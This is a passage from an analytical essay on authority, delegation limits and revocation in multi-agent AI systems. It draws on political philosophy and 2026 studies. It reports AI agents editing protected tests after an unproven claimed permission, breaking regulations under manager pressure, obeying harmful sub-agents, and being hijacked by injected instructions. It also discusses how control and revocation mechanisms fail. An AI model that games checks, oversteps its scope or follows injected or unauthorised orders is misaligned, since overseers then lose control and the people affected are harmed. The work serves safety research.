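*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met its standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The index would therefore not have helped a manager choose between them. Ability also varied by task, since two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

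The models chose their own output over better work by humans. An orchestrator with this bias would favour its own plan over a sub-agent's objection and count the disagreement as further proof of its good judgement. Language models also tend to favour the judgements of other models from the same family, even after researchers control for quality, so a second model from the same developer may be a poor choice to settle the dispute.

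Epoch compared models with people at a single organisation, not orchestrators with sub-agents. An orchestrator that falls short of Epoch's standard could still be better than every agent it directs. But Epoch's staff could grade the work because they knew how to do it. A manager who doesn't know how to migrate a database needs someone who does to grade the work, and that can't be the orchestrator whose authority is in question.

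This kind of proof can accumulate. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A company could widen an orchestrator's authority in the same way, one kind of decision at a time.

### When the abler party is beyond checking

Rost argues that theories of legitimacy assume rulers and ruled have a roughly equal ability to understand, which he calls cognitive comparability. Rawls requires that citizens be able to assess the reasons for their laws, and Raz requires that they be able to judge an authority's record. Philip Pettit thinks people are free only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, so they must be able to contest what their rulers do. People can't do any of these things if they can't understand their rulers' thinking at all.

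To test the assumption, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution. A constitution gives it one limited job, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Human institutions can override or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate. The system at least tries to do what they asked. Rost then applies six conditions, each of which he considers necessary.

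| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the justification for its power | Fails: they could not follow its reasoning even with full access to it |
| Accountability | It explains its decisions and faces consequences for bad ones | Uncertain: depends partly on better tools for interpreting AI systems |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Uncertain: nobody has shown how to guarantee this at such a level of ability |
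| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does | Fails: the gap in ability itself gives it power they can't control |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails: it does almost everything better, so its remit keeps growing |
| Institutional resilience | The wider system survives if it breaks down | Fails: too much depends on a single agent |

Rost thinks better institutions might repair the last two, for instance independent courts that enforce the limits of the mandate. Legitimacy and non-domination are harder to repair, because existing theories don't explain what it would mean to justify or contest a decision when one side can't follow the other's reasoning.

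Some of the failures also have a common cause. If overseers can't judge performance at all, explanations, questioning and dismissal all lose their value. By contrast, legislators can question a central bank's governors and eventually replace them even if the bank explains itself badly, because anyone can see whether inflation is on target.

The argument from results is also weaker for a vastly more capable authority, because it would change events so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It might also be the only party able to judge whether the measures of success were good ones. The authority would then have largely produced and graded the evidence of its own success.

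A critic may object that Rost's choice of conditions settled the outcome in advance. He takes them mostly from democratic and republican theory, which already values public understanding, and applies them to something nobody can understand. He replies that existing institutions fare differently under the same conditions, since central banks do fairly well on accountability while COMPAS does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the conditions can distinguish between cases, but it won't persuade someone who cares only about results. The point about measuring success answers that person better, because they too need a way to find out what the results are.

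Rost's argument mostly doesn't apply between agents that run on the same model, because they can follow the same reasoning. A sub-agent may not know why it has received an order, but the orchestrator can tell it. Rost calls this kind of gap *opacity* and distinguishes it from *incomprehensibility*, which remains even when the reasoning is fully disclosed. A small model that works under a much larger one may be unable to understand its reasoning even then. But if the small model has no standing, its failure to understand wrongs nobody, and a developer who can judge the orchestrator may decide on the small model's behalf.

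The argument still applies to the people at the top of the chain. A manager might treat the orchestrator's logs, explanations and results as three separate checks, but if she can't evaluate any of them without the orchestrator's help, she has no independent check. Rost's account of growing remits also applies to companies. A manager who is pleased with the migration may next put the orchestrator in charge of payroll, and then hiring. She properly authorises each step but never decides to let the orchestrator run the company.

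For simplicity, Rost imagines a single AI system without equals, though he allows that several systems checking one another might do better on non-domination and resilience. A company can arrange such a check by asking an equally able agent from another developer to examine its orchestrator's work. The manager then has to judge between two experts, as patients do when they get a second opinion. This is easier than judging one expert alone, unless both agents learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

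### Emergencies

The case for basing authority on competence is strongest when there is no time to ask anyone. An example is a version of the earlier case in which the vendor's system is leaking customers' private records and the customer company's orchestrator has found the fault, but it is 3 a.m. and none of the vendor's staff answers.

The vendor's agent has good reason to let the orchestrator direct the repair. The vendor would almost certainly want this, which is roughly why agency law allows substitutes in an emergency. A functionalist would add that stopping the leak is morally urgent. Darwall thinks bystanders can demand that a man get off someone else's foot, and by the same reasoning anyone may demand that the leak stop. The orchestrator's ability makes it the one that should work out *how* to stop the leak, but would not justify giving it any wider control.

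Ancient Rome limited emergency power in a similar way. According to Rost, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority, but for six months at most and only to preserve the existing constitution. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned immediately. The arrangement worked because the dictator was not far more capable than everyone else, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and had a reputation to lose. Modern emergency powers have often outlived their emergencies. Rost cites the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino, who found that the means of granting such powers are stronger than the means of ending them. Success adds to the danger, because when a capable agent exceeds its mandate and gets good results, people readily approve afterwards.

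The orchestrator might therefore order the vendor's agent to halt outgoing transfers, preserve the logs and keep calling the staff. The vendor can easily reverse the halt in the morning. The orchestrator should not order the agent to delete records, move them to another company's servers or grant it permanent administrator access, since the effects would outlast the leak. The emergency also does not entitle the orchestrator to improve the vendor's slow support service.

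The orchestrator's authority should end when the leak stops, when someone from the vendor answers, or after a fixed time, whichever comes first. Because the software can send hundreds of orders in an hour, thirty minutes is a more sensible limit than six months, though the right figure depends on how fast the harm is spreading and how soon a person is likely to wake up. If the leak continues past the limit, someone else should decide whether to extend the authority, such as an agent the vendor has named for the purpose, because an orchestrator that could renew its own powers by announcing that the crisis was not over would have no limit.

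The Roman dictator did not appoint himself, and an orchestrator should not be the only judge of whether there is an emergency. The vendor's agent can take a few seconds to check its own logs for the leak and try to reach the staff itself. The choice is much harder if only an irreversible step would help, such as wiping a server before an intruder copies the medical records on it. If the agent can confirm that an intact backup exists elsewhere, it can reasonably comply. Otherwise it must risk one permanent loss to prevent another, on the advice of an orchestrator whose reasoning it may be unable to check. The vendor should make that choice, and it can do so in advance by telling its agent which records it would rather lose than expose.

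## Whether limits and revocation work along a chain of delegation

A vendor can decide in advance what another company's orchestrator may order during an emergency, and for how long. These limits help only if they still apply when the orchestrator passes work to other agents, and if someone can end the arrangement early.

### What an agent can pass on

Attenuation is the rule that a delegate may pass on no more authority than it holds. Under this rule, an agent's authority is at most the overlap of all the grants above it in the chain. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, writes a scope as S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources an agent may use, A the types of action it may take, D the kinds of data it may handle, and X the pairs of actions it may not combine. If an agent with scope S₁ delegates to one whose role has scope S₂, the second agent's scope is

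S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The second agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but it must obey the prohibitions in either.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes several other kinds of limit. A delegation may hold only under a certain condition. For example, an email agent could be allowed to read a mailbox only from inside the company's network. A delegation may also end at a set time, pass through no more than a set number of further agents, or need approval from some number of people.

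Suppose the manager in the database migration had written out all of the orchestrator's limits, and the orchestrator then tried to give the coding agent more authority than it had itself.

| Limit | The manager grants the orchestrator | The orchestrator tries to grant the coding agent | The coding agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Customer records | Customer records and payroll | Customer records |
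| Actions | Read and copy | Read, copy and delete | Read and copy |
| Spending | $200 | $300 | $200 |
| Condition | Only from the company's network | Only while the old database is locked | Both conditions |
| Time | Until midnight | Until 2 a.m. | Until midnight |
| Depth | One further delegation | One further delegation | No further delegation |
| Approvers | Two for any purchase above $100 | One for any purchase above $100 | Two for any purchase above $100 |

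In Muruaga's design, software outside the models calculates the limit in the last column, so the orchestrator can't raise it by writing "$300". A prompt telling a model to ask before deleting anything is a much weaker safeguard, because the model may ignore it.

The software must also be able to determine which of two scopes is narrower. Comparing sums of money is easy, but it is hard to say whether "tidy up the old database" allows less than "prepare the old database for retirement". Ibrahim and Li leave this ordering to whoever writes the rules for each field of work.

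Even perfect attenuation would not stop the order to skip the backup. The coding agent is allowed to read and copy records, so it needs no further permission to copy them without backing them up first. Muruaga acknowledges that the design limits what authority an agent can use but does not determine whether a permitted action is right. The manager could add a condition, enforced by software, that nobody may write to the new database until a backup exists, but she would have to think of it beforehand.

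### Five sub-agents with $200 each

Suppose the orchestrator starts five sub-agents and lets each spend up to $200. None of them has more than the manager allowed, so all five grants satisfy attenuation, but together the sub-agents can spend $1,000.

The orchestrator could give each of them $40 instead. A sub-agent that needed $60 of storage would then have to stop, even if the other four had spent nothing. A shared budget avoids this, as long as each agent reserves money before spending it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) stresses that checking the balance and reserving the money must be a single step that nothing can interrupt. If two agents see $80 left and each spends $60, they exceed the budget by $40. If the first agent's $60 is reserved as soon as it checks, the second sees only $20 left.

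*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on a payment system from the company ChainIT, adds a credential that works once, for one exact payment. An agent that changes the payee or the amount after approval can't use the credential.

Muruaga's scheme also gives each chain a budget, with ceilings on things like computing cost and irreversible effects. Muruaga proves that the damage an agent could do never increases from one step of the chain to the next, as long as each agent starts from the amount the agents above it have already used. But the proof covers only agents along a single chain. Five sub-agents working in parallel could all start from the same figure and together exceed the budget, so they also need a shared running total.

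Failed connections make the total spent uncertain. If a request to buy storage times out, the orchestrator doesn't know whether the purchase went through, and trying again could buy the storage twice. Zhou and Zhang would keep the money reserved until the seller confirms what happened, and label both attempts with the same identifier so that the seller can recognise a repeat. Repeats are harder to recognise with AI agents than with ordinary software, because an agent may respond to the timeout by splitting the purchase in two or trying another seller, and those requests would carry new identifiers. A shared budget also works only if every purchase goes through it, and a sub-agent with a stored card number could bypass it.

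### Harmless permissions that combine

The coding agent needs to read customer records, and it may reasonably need to email the vendor's support desk. With both permissions, it can email the records to the vendor. The orchestrator could also make this leak possible by giving one permission to each of two sub-agents, even though neither could leak the records alone.

Muruaga's software therefore keeps a history of the whole session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. To test it, Muruaga inserted an attacker's command into each run after the agent's first legitimate action, so that the result would not depend on whether the model was fooled. The software cut the share of attacks that extracted data from 75–100 per cent to zero on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in what agents read. Checking each action against the declared task also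 cut the success rate of attempts to manipulate data or settings from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. However, the agents scored 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points lower on their legitimate tasks in the two setups tested.

Muruaga's guarantee assumes that somebody has listed every harmful combination and that the software evaluates actions one at a time. The first assumption is less likely to hold. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) replaces the list with a more general rule that no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something outside. The session keeps these properties even after an agent gives up a permission, and the agent's sub-agents inherit them. A coding agent that has read both a web page and the customer records therefore can't gain access to email by giving up access to the records. The rule assumes that the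 system discards the session's memory at the end, and it can't restrict data that an agent has handed to an unrelated party.

An agent can infer something harmful from data that sub-agents were each entitled to retrieve. One sub-agent might retrieve customers' birth dates and postcodes, and another a list of anonymous complaints with the same details. An agent that combined the two could identify the customers who complained. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports an attack that split legitimate requests into parts that were each harmless but together broke security rules. It succeeded 71 per cent of the time across 14 business scenarios. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved, partly because agents find new sources as they work and nobody can specify exactly how a neural network will combine them.

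### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is an agent that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The vendor's agent could easily become one, because it can open every customer's database, while the orchestrator's company has rights to only one. Suppose the orchestrator asks it to copy "our records and any linked accounts", and some of those accounts belong to another company. The vendor's agent has permission to open them, so an ordinary permission check would let it copy them. Attenuation doesn't help either, because the vendor's agent hasn't passed on any authority.

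The usual remedy is to check whom an agent is acting for as well as what it may do. In Ibrahim and Li's model, an agent can open a file only if its chain of delegation starts with a person who may open that file. The agent also needs an active session and a delegation that both cover the file. The vendor's agent could then open another company's database only for a task started by someone entitled to those records.

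Their model assumes a central service that all the agents can reach and trust, which the vendor and its customers may not have. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that an organisation's control shrinks as its agents deal with outsiders. It can govern every agent in its own system, but not every agent in an environment it shares with other organisations under agreed rules. On the open internet, there may be no common authority at all.

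An agent can also become a confused deputy by misusing information. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who lets an agent send a summary to a contact at a partner firm. The agent can use a trusted directory to identify the contact as Alice, since the user left that choice open. But if a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would add a recipient, which the document has no authority to do.

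Limits can disappear even when nobody asks for more authority. In the same example, the software might turn permission to send one summary to Alice into a credential that allows the agent to send mail to anyone. The mail service would then accept a message to Bob, because it never received the restriction. Tallam describes a real business platform, built by competent engineers, that was supposed to confine each user to one workspace. When the step that confined them failed, with no attacker involved, the software gave the user wider access instead of refusing the request.

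### OpenAI's rule for sub-agents

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec requires a model and its user to share a clear understanding of a task's scope, including which smaller goals the model may pursue, what costs and side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in fields such as allowed tools, latest time and maximum cost, so that the platform can enforce it. Every scope includes a timer, and when it runs out the model must stop until someone confirms a new scope. The model may not exceed the scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest.

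A model that delegates work must make sure its sub-agents, any third parties, and their sub-agents in turn all work "under the same scope". They must also respect later changes to that scope, including requests to stop work.

Attenuation could be stricter than this. A testing agent that works under the same scope as the orchestrator may have access to the customer records when it needs only test data, although OpenAI says elsewhere that a scope should grant as little access as possible. If the orchestrator copies a $200 maximum into five assignments, the agents could again spend $1,000 in total, unless everyone understands the $200 as a shared limit. The orchestrator can set the terms for sub-agents it starts itself, but it has little power to make the vendor's agent stop when asked.

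### How long authority outlasts its withdrawal

A company may want to withdraw an agent's authority because the task is finished, a password has leaked, or someone has changed the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends distinguishing suspended agents from retired ones and keeping the records of both. A company that suspects an attack can then stop an agent without destroying the evidence.

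An agent usually proves its authority with a digital credential, and the simplest way to limit that authority is to let the credential expire. Suppose a company checks an agent's authority only when it issues a 15-minute credential, and a manager withdraws the authority a moment later. An agent that makes two calls a second could make up to 1,800 more calls (15 × 60 × 2) before the credential expires, while a person who clicked once every ten seconds could make 90.

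*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares credential expiry with three alternatives. In its main simulation, agents made 100 calls per time step and credentials lasted 60 steps.

| Method | Most calls that can follow a withdrawal | Calls in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The credential expires | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| The system checks when the agent uses the credential | Speed × (network delay + checking delay) | 2,400 |
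| The company notifies every agent at once | Speed × network delay | 500 |
| The credential lapses after 50 calls | 50 | 50 |

Parakhin fixed the speed and the delays in advance, so the results largely follow from the formulas. They still show that only the last limit, on the number of calls, stays the same when agents get faster. That limit applies to each credential separately, so five sub-agents with 50 calls each could make 250. An agent can also delete a database with a single call, so the company would do better to require fresh authorisation immediately before any irreversible action.

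Notifying every agent at once is fast, but one offline agent can delay the whole process. The company must then wait or carry on without knowing whether that agent has stopped.

Checks can also come at different points in a job. Tallam notes that a check at the start will miss any permission withdrawn later, while a check at each use of data may halt the job partway through. A third option is to check before delivering the result. That keeps the result from someone who has lost the right to see it, but it comes too late to prevent any purchases or deletions the agent has already made.

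The company must inform outsiders too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that withdrawing an agent's actual authority does not by itself end its apparent authority. If the company dismisses the orchestrator at 10:15 and the vendor, unaware of the dismissal, accepts an order from it at 10:20, the company may still have to pay. The paper proposes sending notice of each withdrawal directly to the other parties' systems and recording when it arrived, so that everyone can later tell how much time passed between the withdrawal and the notice.

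### Stopping an agent in mid-task

An agent that loses its credential may still have work under way. According to *Airlock* (2026), common multi-agent frameworks differ considerably in how well they can interrupt that work. A2A lets the party in charge cancel one task at a time, though according to its documentation "success is not guaranteed". In Microsoft's AutoGen, some tools finish what they are doing even after someone stops the agents. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and number of steps.

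A pause for human approval may also leave other actions running. Suppose the coding agent asks the manager whether it may delete the old database while another sub-agent is about to email every customer. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested four designs that pause for approval, and in all of them a parallel action could finish before anyone had a chance to reply, so the email could go out however quickly the manager answered. Cancelling a tool also worked in some programming environments but not in others, even when the tool's logic was identical.

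*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a company can wrongly believe it has stopped everything. A controller cancels a task, revokes its credential, and sees the program exit. But the task has already made a reservation with one provider and left a message in a queue, and an agent elsewhere picks up the message and completes the reservation. The controller's three observations were correct, but they didn't rule out another agent continuing the work.

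Zhu and Wang's solution starts by retiring the original authority in a central record, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each outside service then puts a barrier at the point where an action would take effect, and reports what it accepted before the barrier was in place. The system declares the authority closed only when these reports account for everything. If a report is missing, the result is "indeterminate", however long the company has waited. In their tests, which didn't use real outside providers, a scheduled action still went through when the system only cancelled the task or only retired the authority, but not when it combined retirement with barriers. A provider that offers no way to block or look up an action would leave the company uncertain.

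### Cutting one link

Agents often take work from more than one source. The testing agent, for example, might work for both the migration's orchestrator and a payroll orchestrator, and have a helper that reads error logs. If the manager withdraws the migration orchestrator's right to direct the testing agent, and the software cancels everything below that link, it will also stop the testing agent and its helper from working on payroll.

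Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose their authority when someone removes a link e from a network of delegations G:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected by some path to a recognised starting point, such as the company. An agent therefore loses its authority only if every such path used the removed link. The testing agent and its helper keep theirs because the path through payroll survives. Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of agent workflows and found 320 cases in which cancelling everything below the link would have cut off a shared agent that still had another source of authority. Software that covers only one company's agents may make the opposite mistake and miss a sub-agent at another firm that should have lost its authority.

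If the manager ends both orchestrators' rights over the testing agent at once, the software has to remove both links before checking whether a path to the agent remains. If it checks each withdrawal separately, it will find the other path still open both times and leave the agent active.

Under the formula, one surviving path is enough to preserve authority. That would be wrong for an act that needs two approvers, since withdrawing either approval should end the authority. Liu and colleagues also do not specify how agents learn of a withdrawal. Zhu and Wang add that the testing agent may continue work only if its remaining authority covers that work. Without this condition, it could finish the migration's tests under the authority it holds for payroll.

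Revoking authority is itself a use of power. If any agent could revoke a delegation, an attacker could shut down a hospital's agents without breaking into any of them. Liu and colleagues' system therefore accepts a revocation only from the party that made the delegation.

### Half-finished work

If the manager stops the migration at 11 p.m., half the records may be in the new database and half in the old. How much the company can still undo depends on what the agents have already done. *Atomix* (2026) uses the example of an agent booking a trip. The agent can get a refund for a flight hold and cancel a hotel for a fee, but it can't unsend the confirmation email.

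A well-designed job therefore leaves irreversible steps until last. The coding agent could build the new database in a separate area and switch customers over only when everything had arrived. If the manager stopped it before then, the company could discard the copy. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds changes back in this way, and reports that discarding them took about four thousandths of a second in trials with failed agents. Changes can be discarded like this only while the company's own system still holds them.

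Other effects need a new action to make up for them, such as cancelling an order for storage. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that such an action needs its own permission and can itself fail. An agent that has lost all its authority would not be allowed to take it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests that permission for an action should include permission to make up for its effects if the original permission lapses.

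That is sensible, but an orchestrator could describe more copying as cleaning up in order to finish the migration. The company should list the permitted clean-up steps beforehand and set a deadline for them, or give the job to another agent. OpenAI's Spec helps here because under it models should prepare for a sudden stop, for example by doing a trial run and keeping a record of what they have done and how to reverse it.

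Revocation can't undo what an agent has learned either. Taking away the coding agent's access to the customer records stops it from reading more of them, but the ones it has read may remain in its memory or in messages to other agents.

Researchers have done little work on these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27 offered any way to reverse changes. None measured how well a system could undo outside effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

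### Power held on trust

Stolen credentials and faulty agents are practical reasons to make authority revocable. Political philosophers also give a moral reason, which applies even to an agent that makes no mistakes.

Locke argues that a legislature holds its power on trust, for certain ends, and that the people may remove it if it betrays that trust. Whoever appoints a deputy, he says, must "have still a power to discard him, when he fails in his trust". He also denies that a legislature may hand its law-making power to anyone else, because the people gave that power to the legislature and not to a body of its choosing. In Ibrahim and Li's terms, he sets the depth limit at zero. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly proposes that, for AI agents, responsible people should decide in advance which decisions nobody may delegate, and that every chain of authority should lead back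 to a human in a form that people can follow. For example, a manager might let the orchestrator choose who copies the records but keep the decision to delete the originals.

Pettit thinks a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the slave can do as he likes only while the master lets him, and he must take care to keep the master's goodwill. Pettit calls this domination. By the same reasoning, if an orchestrator had permanent access to customers' records and nobody could revoke that access, it would dominate the customers however well it behaved.

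The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who is certain to stay kind takes away much less freedom. On their view, an orchestrator with an excellent record would reduce the customers' freedom less. But a developer can replace the model behind an orchestrator overnight, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do next. Even someone who cares only about the likelihood of harm therefore has good reason to want the orchestrator's authority to be revocable.

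It also matters who can revoke an agent's authority. The manager can protect herself by dismissing the orchestrator, but the customers still depend on the manager, so they may need a regulator, a court, or a right to remove their own records. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes an agent's mandate, its authority to act for someone, from the power to shut it down. If an agent runs on a vendor's computers, a customer company could withdraw the agent's mandate but still have to rely on the vendor to switch it off.

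Fiduciary theory develops the idea of trust further. In law, a fiduciary, such as a trustee or guardian, has discretion over another person's interests and must use it loyally and carefully for that person's benefit. The legal theorists Evan Fox-Decent and Evan Criddle argue that states hold power over their people on similar terms. A small child can't dismiss a guardian, but a court can, so the right to revoke the power doesn't have to belong to the person it serves. This arrangement suits the customers, because few of them could judge whether an orchestrator had failed them.

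Fiduciaries can also do wrong without exceeding their formal powers. Suppose two storage services are equally good, and the orchestrator buys the one its developer sells for $190 instead of the other for $90. It has stayed within the $200 limit but has been disloyal to the company.

Technical limits are not sufficient for legitimacy. A gang of fraudsters could give its agents narrow permissions that expired every minute and stopped at once when revoked. The gang's orders would still have no legitimate authority, because it had no right to give them.

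Technical limits aren't strictly necessary either. A shop owner can put an assistant in charge for an afternoon without software to restrain her, because the assistant understands what the job covers and could lose her wages or reputation if she abused it. An AI agent has no wages to lose and can do a great deal of damage before anyone notices. If an agent could cause serious or permanent harm, its authority is hard to justify unless somebody can actually stop it, which will usually require technical limits. Minor work requires less control. If the manager loses her internet connection for ten minutes, the orchestrator may keep directing file copying, but it should leave anything irreversible until she can stop it again.

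## How AI agents now respond to orders from other agents

The manager in the database migration can revoke the orchestrator's authority, but until she does, the outcome depends on how the other agents respond to its messages. If they can tell an authorized order from one that only looks official, the first agent to receive a bad order may stop it. In 2026 several research teams tested parts of this ability, often by keeping a request or claim the same and changing its apparent source.

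These results concern de facto authority, so they don't show whether an order was legitimate. A refusal doesn't show that an order was illegitimate either, since an agent that rejects everything an orchestrator sends will reject good orders along with bad ones.

### Rank

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six language models play pairs of people such as a school principal and a teacher. One character asked the other for something a model should refuse, using requests from a public collection of unsafe prompts, some as mild as asking for a dirty joke. Depending on the model, the second character complied with 5.2 to 8.1 per cent of requests from someone of lower status and 7.4 to 11.5 per cent from someone of higher status. Every model complied more often when the request came from someone of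 higher status, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points.

Reversing the roles changed both the requester's status and the responder's, so the models may have been deferring to a principal or playing a meek teacher. A model can imitate human deference in a role-play without showing it when it works as a coding agent. Larger models generally showed a smaller effect. When the researchers instructed GPT-5, the newest model tested, to show no such bias, it complied with 0.3 per cent of requests from superiors and 0.2 per cent from subordinates.

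Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, found a larger effect in a simulated company. A reporter told a reviewing agent that an outside vendor had caused an incident, although the company's records showed an internal cause. The researchers ran ten models in four reviewing jobs and attributed the same false claim to four different reporters, with 120 runs for each.

| Who made the claim | Reviewer opened at least one record | Reviewer publicly blamed the vendor |
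|---|---|---|
| A vice-president who controls the reviewer's staffing and performance rating | 78% | 20.0% |
| A senior company lawyer | 93% | 6.7% |
| An intern | 98% | 1.7% |
| An agent with no stated position | 97% | 4.2% |

The reviewers published a conclusion they privately rejected in only 3 of the 480 runs. The main difference was that they investigated less when the claim came from the vice-president. Of the 42 reviewers that opened no records, 37 blamed the vendor, compared with 2 of the 438 that opened at least one. Four of the ten models never blamed the vendor, even when the vice-president did.

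A vice-president has both a title and power over staff, so Ma and colleagues separated the two in another 48 runs. Reviewers reached the wrong conclusion 25 percentage points more often when the reporter had power over them, whether the reporter was a vice-president or an engineer. The title alone did not increase errors. If power had no effect, a difference this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time. The researchers had also chosen two of the three models because they were sensitive to rank in the main study.

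Anthropic found that naming one agent CEO made little difference. The CEO apparently had no way to reward or punish the others, so the result would fit a weak effect of titles alone. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), which isolates the effect of a manager agent's power to send work back, calls the earlier direct evidence on such teams contradictory.

The vice-president was making a claim, not giving an order, and power over a reviewer's staffing isn't evidence of what caused an incident. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "authority deference bias" for cases in which a designated authority sways a decision more than its evidence justifies. Deferring to expertise is often more reasonable, but models can also do this too much. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three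 small models medical questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models more when they were attributed to sources with greater expertise.

Vijjini and colleagues measured whether agents would do something they should refuse, while Ma and colleagues measured whether they would check a plausible claim. The second effect was several times larger. The models and tasks differed too much for a firm comparison, but the results suggest a danger in the migration. A coding agent might refuse an order to destroy records, yet not open the backup folder when the orchestrator says a backup exists.

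### Labels and track records

An orchestrator also has to decide which of its sub-agents to trust. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, gave orchestrators four sub-agents, one of which had a harmful goal. The orchestrator saw a label for each sub-agent, and in some tasks the label misstated the sub-agent's model, its tier or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers ran the benchmark's 1,890 tasks on 16 combinations of orchestrator and surrounding software.

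In the eight combinations that Mao and colleagues analysed most closely, orchestrators obtained the harmful sub-agent's answer in 25.9 per cent of tasks when the family labels were true and 74.6 per cent when the labels were reversed. The harmful answer determined what the system did in 18.1 per cent of tasks with true labels and 25.3 per cent with reversed labels. False labels therefore affected which sub-agents the orchestrators consulted much more than what the system did. In the examples that Mao and colleagues describe, the set of models behind the sub-agents changed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

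On average across the 16 combinations, orchestrators acted on the harmful advice 72.0 per cent of the time even when another sub-agent contradicted it. This figure covers only the uncommon runs in which a contradiction reached the orchestrator. The failure occurred in 760 of 27,826 valid runs.

Mao and colleagues tested whether proving that the labels are genuine would reduce harm. They used one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, in three software set-ups, and the harm score rose in all of them, from 17.6 to 24.1 in one and by only 0.2 points in another. They suggest that proof made the label more persuasive. Proof that a label is genuine doesn't show what the agent is authorized to do. Hiding the labels worked better, improving 20 of 24 measurements. A developer can safely hide which model a sub-agent runs on, but an agent that receives an order still needs to know whom the sender acts for.

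An agent's track record is a better reason to trust it than its brand. Anthropic tested whether Claude models could learn the track records of other agents. In the test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could detect the lies because the scouts' reports overlapped. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. The scouts gave information rather than orders, but Raz requires subjects to judge an authority's performance, and some newer models seem able to do part of this without prompting.

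### Claimed permission

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested how agents respond to claims that a forbidden act has been approved. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each received seven software repair tasks that they could not complete within the rules. Every task contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass, and the instructions forbade changing the test. In some runs, the agents also received a lower-priority message with an unproven claim that a principal had allowed the change.

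The agents changed the protected test in 3 of these 52 runs. Sol changed it in 2 of 18 runs, Gemini in 1 of 14, and Fable in none of 20. Gemini restored the test on its next turn. Both of Sol's changes came when it had tools that made editing easy. It seriously considered the change in 5 of 7 runs with those tools, compared with 1 of 7 when editing was more awkward. With only 7 runs in each group, a single run moves the rate by 14 percentage points.

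The wording of the instructions affected whether Fable reported the problem to a person. Under Zhang's own instructions, it did so in all 13 runs with a claimed permission. Under a second set, which told agents to stop if a test was flawed, it did so in none of 7 runs. Fable respected the restriction under both sets, but only reporting the problem would give a manager the chance to approve the change or correct the test.

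Zhang's agents faced a claim they had no good reason to believe, whereas *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) examines what happens when a manager gives permission without the power to do so. Twelve models acted as a purchasing assistant at a simulated company. Their instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation covering large purchases, and suppliers with the required certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the size of the fine, and repeated each request 25 times. Before the researchers added any pressure from managers or colleagues, the models recommended a certified supplier between 43.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time.

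When the researchers then added a manager's general permission to use any supplier, compliance with the regulation fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy of cutting costs reduced compliance even more reliably. Neither a manager nor a board can waive state law, so checking that the message came from them would not prevent the mistake. The models mentioned the regulation in 96 per cent of the 6,743 violations that the researchers classified across the study, so ignorance doesn't explain the result.

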